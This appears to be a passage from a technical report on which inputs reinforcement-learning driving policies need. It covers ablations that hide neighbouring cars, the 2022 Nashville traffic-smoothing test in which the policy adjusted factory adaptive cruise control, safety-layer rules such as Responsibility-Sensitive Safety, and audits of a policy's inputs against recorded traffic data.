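Past observations help because a leader in stop-and-go traffic speeds up and slows down around the average speed of the road ahead. If its last six speeds were 4, 6, 8, 6, 4 and 2 m/s, the average is 5 m/s, so the latest reading alone would be a large underestimate. Without the earlier readings, accelerations in the imitator's traffic were 15 percent larger. Fuel economy hardly changed, so memory would have seemed unnecessary if only fuel had been measured.

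### Hiding whole neighbours

Haklidir (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, hid nearby cars from a policy in highway-env. The policy received the positions and velocities of the four nearest vehicles, but at each step each of them had a fixed chance of being left out. Hidden cars stayed on the road, so the policy could still hit them. Haklidir also added noise to the inputs and increased it along with the share of hidden cars.

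The table compares a policy that received only the latest observation with one that received the latest three. Training also pulled the second policy's actions weakly towards those of a teacher policy that received the full state.

| Chance that a neighbour is hidden | Return, latest observation only | Return, three observations and teacher | Collision rate, three observations and teacher |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
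| 10% | 136.6 | 138.2 | 17.8% |
| 25% | 81.9 | 121.7 | 20.9% |
| 50% | 75.2 | 96.2 | 26.7% |

The three-observation policy's return fell by 30 percent between the top and bottom rows, and its collision rate rose by half. After only 50,000 steps of training, even the top row's collision rate is far too high for a real road. The figures are useful for comparing conditions but do not predict how often a finished system would crash.

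Haklidir separately varied the number of observations given to the policy, with neighbours hidden 25 percent of the time. The return was 108.7 with one observation, 118.3 with two, 126.6 with three and 121.9 with five. Most of the benefit arises because a neighbour is missing from three observations in a row only 1.6 percent of the time, so the policy nearly always has a recent position and speed for it. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and the returns of a similar method varied by about 14 points between runs. The gain from one observation to three is only slightly larger than that, and the drop from three to five may be chance.

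The teacher seems to have helped at least as much as memory. With one observation and the same share of hidden cars, the return was 81.9 without a teacher and 108.7 with one. Like the full-state critic described earlier, the teacher is used only during training, so the car needs no extra sensor.

These experiments hid cars at random, so a car could disappear at one step and reappear at the next. On a road, a truck can hide a car for several seconds, and three observations in quick succession would all miss it. Haklidir acknowledges that random hiding resembles a noisy sensor more than a lasting blind spot.

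Haklidir also found that a common warning signal fails when cars are missing from the observations. The signal was uncertainty, measured as disagreement among five networks trained to predict the next observation. A hidden car was recorded as zeros in both the input and the observation to be predicted, so all five networks learned to predict zeros and agreed with one another.

### Average reward and collisions

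A small change in average reward can hide a large change in collisions. Xie and Liu's comparison of four learning algorithms shows this, although it gave all four the same full state and so did not test the effect of removing neighbour information. The deep Q-network earned more reward on average than fitted value iteration, but it collided in 79 of 20,000 test drives, compared with 20 for fitted value iteration.

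An extra 59 collisions in 20,000 drives affect about 0.3 percent of drives. If each collision subtracts 100 points, the average reward falls by only about 0.3 points, which a slightly higher speed on the other drives can easily offset. An ablation that reports only return, fuel or traffic flow can therefore miss the increase in collisions, which is the most important harm.

Collision rates can also mislead if the simulator itself prevents crashes. In *Tactical Decision Making for Emergency Vehicles Based on A Combinational Learning Method*, Niu, Hu and colleagues (2020) gave an emergency vehicle's policy the presence, speed and distance of neighbouring cars, and included cars further ahead when the vehicle was driving fast. The trained policy had no collisions, but the simulator, SUMO, blocked lane changes that failed its safety checks. A policy without the neighbours' speeds might also have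 had no collisions, because SUMO would still have used those speeds to block unsafe lane changes.

### Working out a speed from past positions

The lane-changing policy of Wang and colleagues received only the occupancy of each cell. But like the policy in *DRNet*, it received three successive frames, so it could estimate speeds from the changes between them, though such estimates can be far off.

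Suppose the cells are 5 m long, the grid moves with the ego vehicle, and the frames span one second. The car ahead appears one cell closer in the last frame than in the first. It may have barely crossed the line between the two cells, or it may have moved almost 10 m, from the far edge of one to the near edge of the next. The closing speed could be anything between 0 and 10 m/s. The natural estimate of 5 m/s can therefore be wrong by almost 5 m/s, and the middle frame does not reduce this worst case. In general, for cells of length $d$ and frames spanning a time $T$, the error in the estimated closing speed can approach

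$$\frac{d}{T}$$

Wang and colleagues used cells only 1 m long, but their frames spanned about 0.2 seconds, so the possible error is again about 5 m/s. For the slow car in the earlier example, 30 m ahead with a closing speed of 15 m/s, the estimated closing speed could be from 10 to 20 m/s. The braking that seems necessary would then range from 1.7 to 6.7 m/s², while the correct value is 3.75 m/s². Wang and colleagues did not train a version with a single frame, so it isn't possible to tell from their results whether the policy used the motion at all.

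Frames further apart make the estimate more precise but also more out of date. If the car ahead is braking at a steady rate $a$, its average speed over the last $T$ seconds differs from its present speed by $aT/2$, which brings the possible error to

$$\frac{d}{T} + \frac{aT}{2}$$

With 5 m cells and a car braking at 3 m/s², the error in the car's estimated speed is smallest when the frames span about 1.8 seconds, but it can still reach 5.5 m/s. If the frames span 5 seconds, it can reach 8.5 m/s. A policy can reduce this error by also estimating the braking, but coarse cells make that estimate unreliable too.

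Leaving out neighbour speeds matters much less if the policy has accurate distances and some memory, because it can then estimate the speeds from successive positions. When Makantasis and colleagues estimate a speed from two positions with errors of 10 cm, the result for a car at constant speed is wrong by at most 0.2 m/s if the measurements are one second apart, compared with 2 m/s if they are a tenth of a second apart. Leaving out the distances as well removes the information from which the policy could recover the speeds.

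### Why a presence flag reveals so little

A flag that is true whenever a car is within 80 m changes only when a car enters or leaves that range. If the ego vehicle approaches the slow car at 15 m/s, the flag turns true at 80 m and stays true for 5.3 seconds, until impact. The flag also stays true behind a harmless car that holds a steady 70 m gap. Five seconds after the flag turns true, the slow car is only 5 m away and braking can no longer prevent a crash, but the flags from those 5 seconds are the same as they would be behind the harmless car.

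A policy with memory can estimate the gap when the flag changes. When the flag turns true, the car ahead is probably about 80 m away, unless it has just cut in from another lane. If the policy then slows down until the flag turns false, the gap has grown back to 80 m. By repeating this, it could roughly estimate the speed of the car ahead. But it would have to keep drifting in and out of range, causing the same large gaps and needless braking as a cautious policy.

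### What recurrent networks add

Designers have to choose in advance how many past observations a policy receives. A recurrent network instead carries a summary forward and updates it at every step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the latest observation, $a_t$ is the action, and $h_t$ is the summary, a list of numbers that the network learns to use. Training adjusts both $f$, the rule for updating the summary, and the policy $\pi$. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes this as the typical approach when an agent's observations are incomplete, and names two common designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). Both have learned gates that control how much of the old summary to keep.

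Such a network can average many noisy positions into one steady speed estimate. It can also keep track of a car that has been hidden behind a truck for three seconds, long after a window of three closely spaced frames has lost it. But it can only combine information that appeared in some observation. If every observation is "true", a dangerous approach and harmless following produce the same summary.

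The driving experiments offer little evidence on how well memory works in traffic. Vinitsky and colleagues used no memory beyond simple timers and suggest LSTMs for future work. Haklidir did not test a recurrent policy and names this as a limitation. In Gözel's simpler control problem, described earlier, adding memory did not correct the learning error.

### The inputs and traffic these experiments left untested

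None of the policies in these ablations drove without any data on the speed of the car ahead.

| Study | Information removed | Information kept about the car ahead | Other traffic in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Bottleneck totals, or cars beyond a set range | Speed and gap, if in range | Formula-driven cars |
| Fu, in Jang and colleagues | Traffic speeds further down the highway | Speed and gap | Formula-driven cars behind a recorded leader |
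| *Learning energy-efficient driving behaviors by imitating experts* | Downstream speed and past observations | Speed and gap | Formula-driven cars |
| Haklidir | Random neighbours at each step | Position and velocity, unless hidden | Simulated highway-env cars |

A direct test would be to train two highway policies that differ only in whether they receive neighbour speeds, and compare their collisions. Two recent papers are relevant, but neither runs this test. *V-Max* (2025) compares collision rates for four sets of inputs in Waymax, but every set includes the eight closest road users, so the comparison does not show the effect of removing them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) concludes that compact inputs are usually enough for following a car or keeping a lane, but may not be for merging, changing lanes or crossing intersections.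 Those compact inputs typically include the relative speed and distance of surrounding traffic, so this conclusion does not support leaving that information out.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) removed randomly chosen vehicles from the simulated road itself, not just from the policy's inputs. A policy trained by imitation drove worse on the emptier road, even though it should have been easier. This suggests that the policy used other cars as cues for where or how to drive, as well as obstacles to avoid. Ablations without retraining can therefore mislead, because a policy can get worse when an input is removed even if the input was not needed for safety.

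Only Fu's test used recorded highway traffic. The lead vehicle replayed a speed profile recorded on Interstate 24 near Nashville. This is reasonable because drivers react much less to the car behind than to the car ahead. The cars behind the imitator still followed the Intelligent Driver Model, so the test could not show how human drivers would respond to the imitator's larger gaps. The imitator was a candidate for the 2022 highway test with 100 cars, but the team deployed a different controller.

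## Whether another part of the car can supply what the policy lacks

The controller the team did deploy received neither the speed of the car ahead nor the gap to it, yet it ran in dense morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. It could do so because it did not control the brakes directly and only changed the settings of the car's factory adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead. The ACC measured that gap with its own radar, while a human driver steered and supervised. The test is therefore good evidence of how the rest of a car can make up for inputs the controller lacks, though only weak evidence that driving is possible without those inputs.

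### Five versions of the policy

CIRCLES, a research project run from several US universities, organised the test to smooth stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic repeatedly slows and speeds up for no apparent reason. Its goal, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025), was to make freeway traffic at least 10 percent more energy-efficient. Jang and colleagues trained the policy and describe how it changed over five versions.

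| Version | Output | Information about the car ahead | Main change to the reward | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceleration | Speed and gap | Penalties for the car's own fuel use and acceleration | Crashes and very large gaps |
| 2 | Acceleration | Speed and gap | One point per time step, and a penalty for gaps outside set limits | Crashes and very large gaps, and usually worse fuel economy |
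| 3 | Acceleration | Speed, earlier speeds and gap | Fuel use of the 24 cars behind also counts | No crashes, 20% better fuel economy, largest gap allowed |
| 4 | Acceleration | Speed, earlier speeds and gap | Small penalty for large gaps | Reasonable gaps, 23% better fuel economy |
| 5, deployed | ACC speed and gap settings | Whether a car is within about 80 m | Penalty for departing from a target speed | Reasonable gaps, 23% better fuel economy |

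In version 1, every term of the reward was a penalty, so the policy could reduce its total penalty by crashing. If the penalty is half a point per second of driving, a crash that ends the run 40 seconds early avoids 20 points. Versions 1 and 2 both received the leader's speed and the gap, so a missing input cannot explain why they crashed. Version 3 did not crash, but Jang and colleagues had changed the inputs, the reward and the length of the training runs together, and their results do not separate the three effects.

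Version 5 then matched the fuel economy of version 4 without using the leader's speed or the gap as inputs. The policy also stopped controlling the brakes in version 5, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing those inputs.

They were removed for practical reasons. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that every car in the fleet had a forward radar for its ACC, but the researchers' software could not read the radar data on every model. Most of the cars also had to go back to their manufacturers, which ruled out invasive changes. A policy that needed no data about the leader and only adjusted ACC settings could run on nearly 100 cars, while one that commanded acceleration could run on only a few.

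Jang and colleagues describe the fleet as 100 Nissan Rogues, while Lee and colleagues say it also included Cadillac XT5s and Toyota RAV4s. The Toyotas ran a different controller, so the learned policy probably drove somewhat fewer than 100 cars.

### How the policy and the cruise control shared the work

The policy consisted of two neural networks, one for speeds below 60 mph and one for speeds above. Both received the car's speed, a target speed, a recommended maximum gap, the two current ACC settings, the flag for a car within about 80 m, and a few recent accelerations. The low-speed network also received target speeds for points 200 m, 500 m and 1 km ahead, and the car's actual and requested speeds over the past ten time steps (about a second).

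The target speeds came from a central server, which combined the delayed commercial traffic feed with speeds that the test cars reported every second. Lee and colleagues averaged the estimated traffic speed $v$ over a stretch of length $w$ ahead of each car:

$$v_{\text{target}}(t,x) = \frac{1}{w}\int_{x}^{x+w} v(t,y)\,dy$$

If traffic is moving at 25 m/s for the next 500 m and at 5 m/s for the 500 m after that, the target over the kilometre is 15 m/s. A car that slows towards this target early opens a gap in front and can then drive through the slow stretch without stopping.

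The policy's output was a speed setting and one of three gap settings, which correspond to about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds of driving. At 30 m/s, these are gaps of 36, 45 and 60 m. The ACC turned the settings into acceleration. Lee and colleagues model it with two functions, one for an open road and one for following another car:

$$a = f_p(v, v_{\text{set}}), \qquad a = f_q(v, v_{\text{lead}}, h, g_{\text{set}})$$

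Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_{\text{lead}}$ is the leader's speed, $h$ is the gap, and $v_{\text{set}}$ and $g_{\text{set}}$ are the two settings. The second function includes both variables missing from the policy's state.

This solves the braking problem in the earlier example of the harmless car and the slow one, even if the policy sets the speed to 30 m/s behind both. The ACC measures the closing speed, so it holds 30 m/s behind the harmless car and brakes behind the slow one. The policy still cannot distinguish the two situations, but this need not cause a crash, because its speed setting is only an upper limit.

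The ACC's reactions also give the policy some information about traffic ahead. If the speed setting is 65 mph and the car slows to 40 mph, there is probably slower traffic ahead. This information arrives only after the ACC has started to brake, which is soon enough to smooth a traffic wave that lasts minutes but may be too late to avoid a collision.

Jang and colleagues added further limits after drivers complained about the ride. The speed setting had to stay between 20 and 73 mph, and could be no more than 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second. The policy therefore could not request a stop. When traffic stopped, the ACC or the driver did all the braking below 20 mph, so the test provides no evidence about how a policy with these inputs would stop behind a stationary queue.

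The test also relied heavily on its drivers. CIRCLES trained 170 of them in person, and they switched the experimental control on and off much like ordinary cruise control. They steered, kept to assigned lanes, and usually switched it off before leaving the highway, so the policy never had to choose a lane, merge or take an exit.

### Fuel savings in simulation

In a simulated jam based on recorded driving from Interstate 24, the deployed policy improved the fuel economy of all traffic by 9.1 percent when it controlled 4 percent of the cars. The gain depended heavily on the kind of traffic. Jang and colleagues also tested the policy in three other scenarios, each with two versions of the software that sets target speeds. The table gives a range where the two versions gave different results.

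| Simulated traffic | Fuel economy, human drivers only | Fuel economy, 4% automated | Average speed, human drivers only | Average speed, 4% automated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bottleneck | 33.6 mpg | 34.6 mpg | 11.6 mph | 12.7 mph |
| Stop-and-go wave | 37.9 mpg | 46.0–49.2 mpg | 40.1 mph | 39.2–39.3 mph |
| Free flow | 36.9 mpg | 36.8 mpg | 71.9 mph | 72.1–72.2 mph |

Fuel economy improved by about 3 percent in the bottleneck and by 21 to 30 percent in the wave. There was nothing to smooth in free flow, where the low-speed network alone would have slowed traffic from 72 mph to 52 mph or less, so the team switched to another network above 60 mph.

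These gains did not require learning. The same comparison included six versions of a controller that did not use reinforcement learning. The best of them reached 43.2 to 44.6 mpg in the wave, a little less than the learned policy, and several slightly outperformed that policy in the bottleneck.

Cars that cut in can reduce the benefit of opening a gap. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested an earlier policy, which received the leader's speed and the gap, on six recorded trajectories. With 4 percent of cars automated, fuel economy on one trajectory improved by 17 percent in simulation, but by only 8 percent once other cars could change lanes. On two calmer trajectories, lane changes increased the gain.

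### What the cameras recorded

The real test had fewer automated cars per mile of traffic than the simulation. *Enabling Mixed Autonomy Traffic Control* (Nice, Bunting and colleagues, 2023) reports at most 58 cars under active control at once in the inbound morning traffic. On the final morning, the test cars made up 2.0 to 2.7 percent of traffic across all lanes, or 2.7 to 3.6 percent in the three lanes they used. Over the week, the fleet drove 22,752 miles in 1,022 hours, far too little to estimate a crash rate. That total also includes driving on the factory ACC alone, and the team kept changing the software during the week.

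A row of 276 roadside cameras recorded nearly every vehicle on a 4.2-mile stretch of road. Jang and colleagues used data from three mornings to compare vehicles at different distances behind the nearest active test car. Vehicles close behind a test car varied their speed less and burned less fuel per second than vehicles further back.

They also plotted speed against acceleration for vehicles travelling below 23 m/s on the final day, and measured the spread of the points by the determinant of their covariance matrix. The determinant was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 m behind a test car and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 m behind. It grows with the square of the area the points cover, so that area was about 16 percent smaller for the closer vehicles.

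Successful smoothing would produce these patterns, but Jang and colleagues warn that they had no record of what the same traffic would have done without the test cars. The distance comparison is a substitute, and differences in congestion could produce a similar pattern. Suppose one car in 40 is a test car. If the vehicles in a lane are 15 m apart from front to front, the test cars are 600 m apart on average, and if the vehicles are 50 m apart, the average is 2 km. Measurements taken far behind a test car therefore include more light, fast traffic, and mixing fast traffic with slow traffic increases the spread of speeds even if the policy has no effect. Restricting the analysis to vehicles below 23 m/s removes part of this problem, but congestion still varies a great deal below that speed.

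The fuel measurement has a similar weakness. Average speeds were also lower close behind the test cars, and a slow car can burn less fuel per second but more per mile. A drop in fuel per second therefore does not show that the traffic used less fuel per mile.

Comparing days is no more reliable. Most of the fleet used its factory ACC on Monday and did not run on Tuesday because of bad weather. Speeds varied less on Friday, when the learned policy was running, but Jang and colleagues think traffic differs too much from day to day to measure energy savings this way.

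*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that, during the same week, a single car with a hand-designed controller reduced speed oscillations in its lane. This is some further evidence that automated cars can smooth real traffic, but it doesn't support the learned policy in particular.

Later publications have not supplied the missing comparison. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* points out that the energy results depend heavily on the models used to estimate fuel use from speed and acceleration, and compares those models with laboratory measurements on real vehicles. Better models would make the fuel estimates more accurate, but could not show what would have happened without the test cars. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses traffic data recorded on the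 same stretch on weekday mornings over nine weeks in 2024. These data show how waves vary in ordinary traffic, but they were recorded about a year and a half after the test, and the study uses them to estimate the potential of smoothing rather than the effect of the 100 cars.

### Faults during the test week

On Monday, the team tried the learned policy on five cars and found several faults. The ACC responded late to new settings, and the server sent only default target speeds or none at all. When a car came to a full stop, its speed setting jumped to 59 mph. If the policy had controlled the throttle, that setting could have driven the car into the one ahead. The ACC, however, treated 59 mph as an upper limit and still had to keep its gap. Under the limits the team eventually adopted, a stationary car would get a setting of 20 mph.

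The software also sometimes misjudged a car's direction. The policy was meant to run only on the westbound side, where the morning jam forms, so the software checked whether the car's latitude was increasing. In standstill traffic, small GPS errors could make a westbound car appear eastbound. On Wednesday, a revised check made the opposite error, identifying some eastbound locations as westbound. The final version compared each position with a map of the highway and took a vote among the ten latest comparisons.

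More than 80 cars ran the policy on Wednesday, when the server went offline for about ten minutes. On Thursday the server responded slowly or not at all, because the database query for the target speeds needed more and more computing power. The team fixed this for Friday by running the query at intervals and storing the result, which made responses over 100 times faster.

These are among the sensor and software faults described at the start of the report. None involved the leader's speed or the gap, and they mostly affected data that the policy needed and the ACC did not. A car that lost its connection to the server had poor information for smoothing traffic, but its ACC could still measure the distance to the car ahead. This independence is a strong practical reason to put collision avoidance in a separate system.

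The ACC also introduced error because the policy had trained with an approximation of it. Lee and colleagues fitted their ACC model to a Nissan Leaf and assumed it would be close enough for the other cars. They also removed abnormal driving from the data, such as moments when another car had just cut in. If the model leaves out a delay, a policy can request another change before the car has responded to the last one. The low-speed network has a record of its earlier requests, which can help it avoid this if the delays in training resemble those on the road.

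### Rules for overriding the policy

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is one kind of safety layer. A policy that adjusts the ACC's settings leaves the factory safety functions in place, but one that commands acceleration directly bypasses them, so engineers must add their own safety layer.

The earlier acceleration policies trained with a simple one. It exaggerates the ego vehicle's speed $v$ before calculating a time to collision:

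$$\tau = \frac{h}{v\left(1+\frac{4}{30}\right)+1-v_{\text{lead}}}$$

When $\tau$ falls to 6 seconds or less, the rule discards the policy's action and brakes at 3 m/s². If the denominator is zero or negative, the rule does not apply. The exaggeration produces the 30 m minimum gap described earlier for two cars driving at 30 m/s.

A second rule prevents very large gaps. The car accelerates at 1.5 m/s² if the gap exceeds both 120 m and the distance it covers in six seconds. Without such a limit, the policy could save the most fuel by stopping.

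The braking rule is cautious behind a slow car but does not guarantee safety. If both cars are driving at 30 m/s, 30 m apart, and the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the rule responds at once but brakes at only 3 m/s². The ego vehicle hits the leader after about 3.5 seconds, with a closing speed of 17 m/s. Jang and colleagues describe the rule as a soft constraint for training and note that the real cars had other protection.

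Responsibility-Sensitive Safety starts from this worst case. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in 2017 as a set of formal rules for automated driving. For two cars in one lane, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v\rho + \frac{a_{\max}\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v+a_{\max}\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

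The formula assumes that the following car accelerates at up to $a_{\max}$ during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the leader brakes at up to $b_{\max}$. The first three terms are the distance the following car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the leader covers while stopping. If the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the following car must begin this response. If the assumptions hold and the following car starts with a safe gap, it cannot hit the leader.

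The next table compares the two rules for an ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s. The response time is 0.5 seconds, $a_{\max}$ is 2 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ is 8 m/s².

| Leader's speed | Gap at which the training rule brakes | Safe gap if the ego vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² | Safe gap if it brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 m/s | 30 m | 119 m | 39 m |
| 15 m/s | 120 m | 161 m | 81 m |
| 0 m/s | 210 m | 175 m | 95 m |

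The training rule leaves much too small a gap when both cars are travelling fast, at least for a car that brakes at only 3 m/s². The table also shows how strongly the formal guarantee depends on the assumed braking. If an engineer assumes 6 m/s² on a road where the tyres can deliver only 3 m/s², the car will keep a gap of 39 m when it needs 119 m. Always assuming the worst also causes problems, because other drivers will cut into a gap of 119 m.

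Lee and colleagues use a closely related rule on the cars that accept acceleration commands. It calculates the highest safe speed for the current gap:

$$v_{\text{safe}} = \sqrt{2b\left(h-s_0+\frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}}\right)}$$

Here $s_0$ is a safety margin, $b$ is the ego vehicle's strongest braking and $b_{\text{lead}}$ is the leader's. With a response time of zero, the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula gives the same speed for a gap of $h-s_0$. The controller calculates three accelerations, one from this safe speed, one from the target speed and one from a prediction of the leader's movement, and applies the lowest. A poor target speed can therefore make the car slower than necessary but cannot cancel the braking.

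All of these rules use the gap and the leader's speed. If the policy's state omits them, a safety layer can compensate only if it receives them itself, so the car must still measure both.

The policy and the layer may also depend on the same sensor. On the test cars, the flag came from the car's own detection of a vehicle ahead, and the ACC needed that detection too. If the radar missed a stopped truck, the flag would be "false", the policy might choose a higher speed, and the ACC would not brake, leaving only the driver to prevent a crash.

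### Bad decisions that a safety layer allows

A layer that controls the gap ahead cannot correct a poor lane change. In the earlier example, the ego vehicle moves left at 30 m/s, 60 m in front of a car travelling at 45 m/s, which would close the gap in 4 seconds. If slower traffic ahead in the new lane makes the ACC brake at 2 m/s², that time falls to 3.3 seconds, even though braking is the correct response to the car in front.

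A wider safety layer could block the manoeuvre. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has rules on reckless cutting in, sideways distance, right of way and limited visibility. If the driver behind needs one second to respond and can brake at 6 m/s², with the other values unchanged, its formula requires a gap of about 174 m. The layer would therefore reject a lane change into a 60 m gap, but it would need sensors that measure the speed of a car approaching from behind, and a forward radar cannot measure that.

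Even a layer with complete information usually checks only whether an action is safe now, and it can reject a bad action more easily than it can find a good plan. Suppose a policy moves into an empty lane that ends in 400 m, next to a continuous line of slow traffic. The move breaks no distance rule. At the end of the lane, the layer keeps the car from forcing its way into the line, so the car stops and waits. Every action was permissible, but the lane choice was poor, and the other cars' speeds would have shown this earlier.

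For the same reason, a crash-free test does not prove that the policy drives well. If the layer fails to prevent a fraction $q$ of the crashes that the policy would otherwise cause, then

$$\text{crashes per km} = q \times \text{necessary overrides per km}$$

If a safety layer fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, a policy that needs an override every 100 km crashes once every 100,000 km on average, and one that needs an override every 10,000 km crashes once every 10 million km. Both would probably finish a 36,000 km test without a crash, but the first would need about 360 overrides and the second about 4, so counting overrides would show the difference much sooner than counting crashes. The real risk may be higher than these figures if the layer tends to fail in the same situations as the policy, as it would if both relied on the same radar.

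Frequent overrides can also mean that the policy has learned to rely on the safety layer. Version 3 of the Nashville policy kept the largest gap that the gap-closing rule allowed. Its behaviour looked controlled because that rule stopped the gap from growing, and Jang and colleagues had to add a penalty for large gaps to change what the policy had learned. They also penalised the acceleration policies whenever the gap went outside the permitted range. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that penalty was 0.6 points per step, compared with 0.18 for the discomfort of braking at 3 m/s², so waiting for the safety layer to brake brought a larger penalty than braking early.

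Some overrides are false alarms. The training rule brakes 210 m behind a stationary car, although an ego vehicle at 30 m/s could wait until 150 m and still stop by braking at the same rate. A strict layer will therefore override a good policy more often than a lenient one would, so comparing two policies by their overrides is fair only if both use the same layer on similar roads.

Counting overrides is harder with ACC, because ACC routinely slows the car behind other traffic. The policy can choose 65 mph while the ACC follows a leader at 55 mph without either having failed. More useful warning signs are hard braking soon after the policy raised the speed setting, gaps much shorter than the chosen one, and moments when the driver had to brake. Jang and colleagues do not report how often these occurred, so their results do not show how much of the safe driving in Nashville was due to the policy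 and how much to the ACC and the drivers.

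## What testing before public roads can show

Cruise control and an attentive driver can hide a policy's mistakes, so engineers need to examine the policy without them. Doing that on a public road would be dangerous, but engineers can run several tests before then. The easiest requires only a list of the planned inputs and a recording of real traffic, so it can be done without a simulator or a trained policy.

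### Checking the inputs against recorded traffic

Suppose a designer plans to give a policy a flag that is true when a car is within 80 m. A traffic recording contains the position of every vehicle on a stretch of road, many times a second. The designer treats each recorded car in turn as the ego vehicle and calculates the flag, the time to collision and the braking needed to avoid the car ahead at each moment. Grouping the moments by flag value shows which situations the policy could not tell apart. The designer then repeats the calculation on the simulator's traffic and compares the results. The figures below are invented, and are for 100,000 moments when the flag is true.

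| Braking needed | Recorded traffic | Simulated traffic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under 0.5 m/s² | 96,900 | 99,700 |
| 0.5 to 2 m/s² | 2,500 | 280 |
| Over 2 m/s² | 600 | 20 |

In the recorded traffic, the same input covers moments that need no braking and moments that need a lot, so the flag would cause state aliasing on this road. Separately, situations that call for firm braking are 30 times as common in the recording as in the simulator, so a policy trained in the simulator would learn a compromise for the wrong mix of situations. The average braking needed would hide both problems because it is close to zero in both columns.

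This audit follows from the conditions for a harmless simplification, but no published study appears to have applied it to a driving policy's inputs. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) did something similar with a different kind of reduced information, comparing actual times to collision with estimates from measurements taken only as cars passed a fixed point. The estimates made dangerous situations look rarer than they were.

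Three public datasets are suitable for auditing highway policies. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues filmed German motorways from a drone for *The highD Dataset* (2018). They also describe the faults of NGSIM, an older American dataset. *I-24 MOTION* (2023) presents recordings from roadside cameras near Nashville.

| Dataset | Highway recordings | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| highD | 110,000 vehicles over 16.5 hours at six sites | About 14 seconds per vehicle, only in sunny, windless weather |
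| NGSIM | 90 minutes on two Californian highways, 2005–06 | False collisions and impossible speeds in the raw data |
| I-24 MOTION | Ten weekday mornings in late 2022 | One vehicle often appears as several fragments |

highD also contains little slow traffic, as *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) points out, so it suits an audit of free-flowing motorways better than one of queues. The ten I-24 mornings fall in the two weeks after the 100-car test. A designer could therefore audit the deployed policy's flag on the road where the policy drove.

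According to *Virtual trajectories for I-24 MOTION* (2023), the fragments make the data unsuitable for studying how one driver follows another over a long distance. That matters less for a policy without memory, because the audit needs only single moments. Position errors are a bigger problem in dense traffic. In a comparison with hand-labelled video, 84 percent of the I-24 positions were accurate to within 3 feet (0.9 m). If two cars' positions are each wrong by that much in opposite directions, the gap between them is wrong by 1.8 m. At a closing speed of 3 m/s, a car 5 m behind another must brake at 0.9 m/s² to avoid a collision, but if the recorded gap is 3.2 m, the calculated braking rises to 1.4 m/s².

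Human drivers also avoid most dangerous situations, so recordings contain few of them, and a policy may get into situations that human drivers rarely reach. The audit can therefore give a designer good reason to reject a reduced state, but finding no problems is only weak evidence in the state's favour.

The comparison with simulated traffic depends heavily on the driver model. *An Assessment of Safety-Based Driver Behavior Modeling in Microscopic Simulation* (2022) simulated an hour of traffic with 2,667 vehicles in VISSIM, a widely used traffic simulator. The time to collision fell to one second or less for 31 vehicles with VISSIM's default driver model and for 210 with an external one. *Highway traffic data* (Kruber, Wurst and colleagues, 2019) analysed how often short times to collision occur in the highD dataset, which designers can use as a reference for judging such figures.

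### Statistical tests for missing history

A more general method tests whether observations have the Markov property. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) developed such a test for choosing state variables. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that these tests can help a designer decide how many past observations to include, or recognise that the true state is partly hidden.

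The nearest published equivalent of the audit is a score by Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Two simpler models then try to predict the remaining error. One uses only the current observation and action, and the other also uses the two previous pairs. If their average squared errors are $E_{\text{now}}$ and $E_{\text{history}}$, the score is

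$$\text{MVS} = \frac{E_{\text{now}} - E_{\text{history}}}{E_{\text{now}}}$$

with negative values set to zero. If history cuts the error from 4 to 3, the score is 0.25.

Mysore tested the score on 16 combinations of a learning algorithm and a control task, adding noise that carried over from one moment to the next. As this carry-over got stronger, the score rose significantly in seven combinations, mostly those with many inputs. It fell in eight, in tasks with few inputs, where the random forest had already fitted the pattern. Reduced states have few inputs by design, so a low score is poor evidence that a reduced state is adequate.

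The "car ahead" flag would probably pass for another reason. It seldom changes, so its current value predicts the next one almost perfectly, earlier values add almost nothing, and the score is near zero. The score measures whether history helps to predict the next input, but safety depends on whether situations that need different actions can produce the same input.

### Comparing it with a full-state policy

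The audit does not measure how much worse a policy will drive without the missing inputs. Engineers can measure that with the ablation described earlier, by training a second policy with the full state and comparing the two. They need to train each policy several times, because luck alone can make one run better than another.

Engineers can first give the full-state and reduced-state policies the same recorded moments and compare the actions they choose. The most useful cases are those where the full-state policy brakes firmly and the reduced-state policy does not. Engineers can then let both policies drive from the same starting positions.

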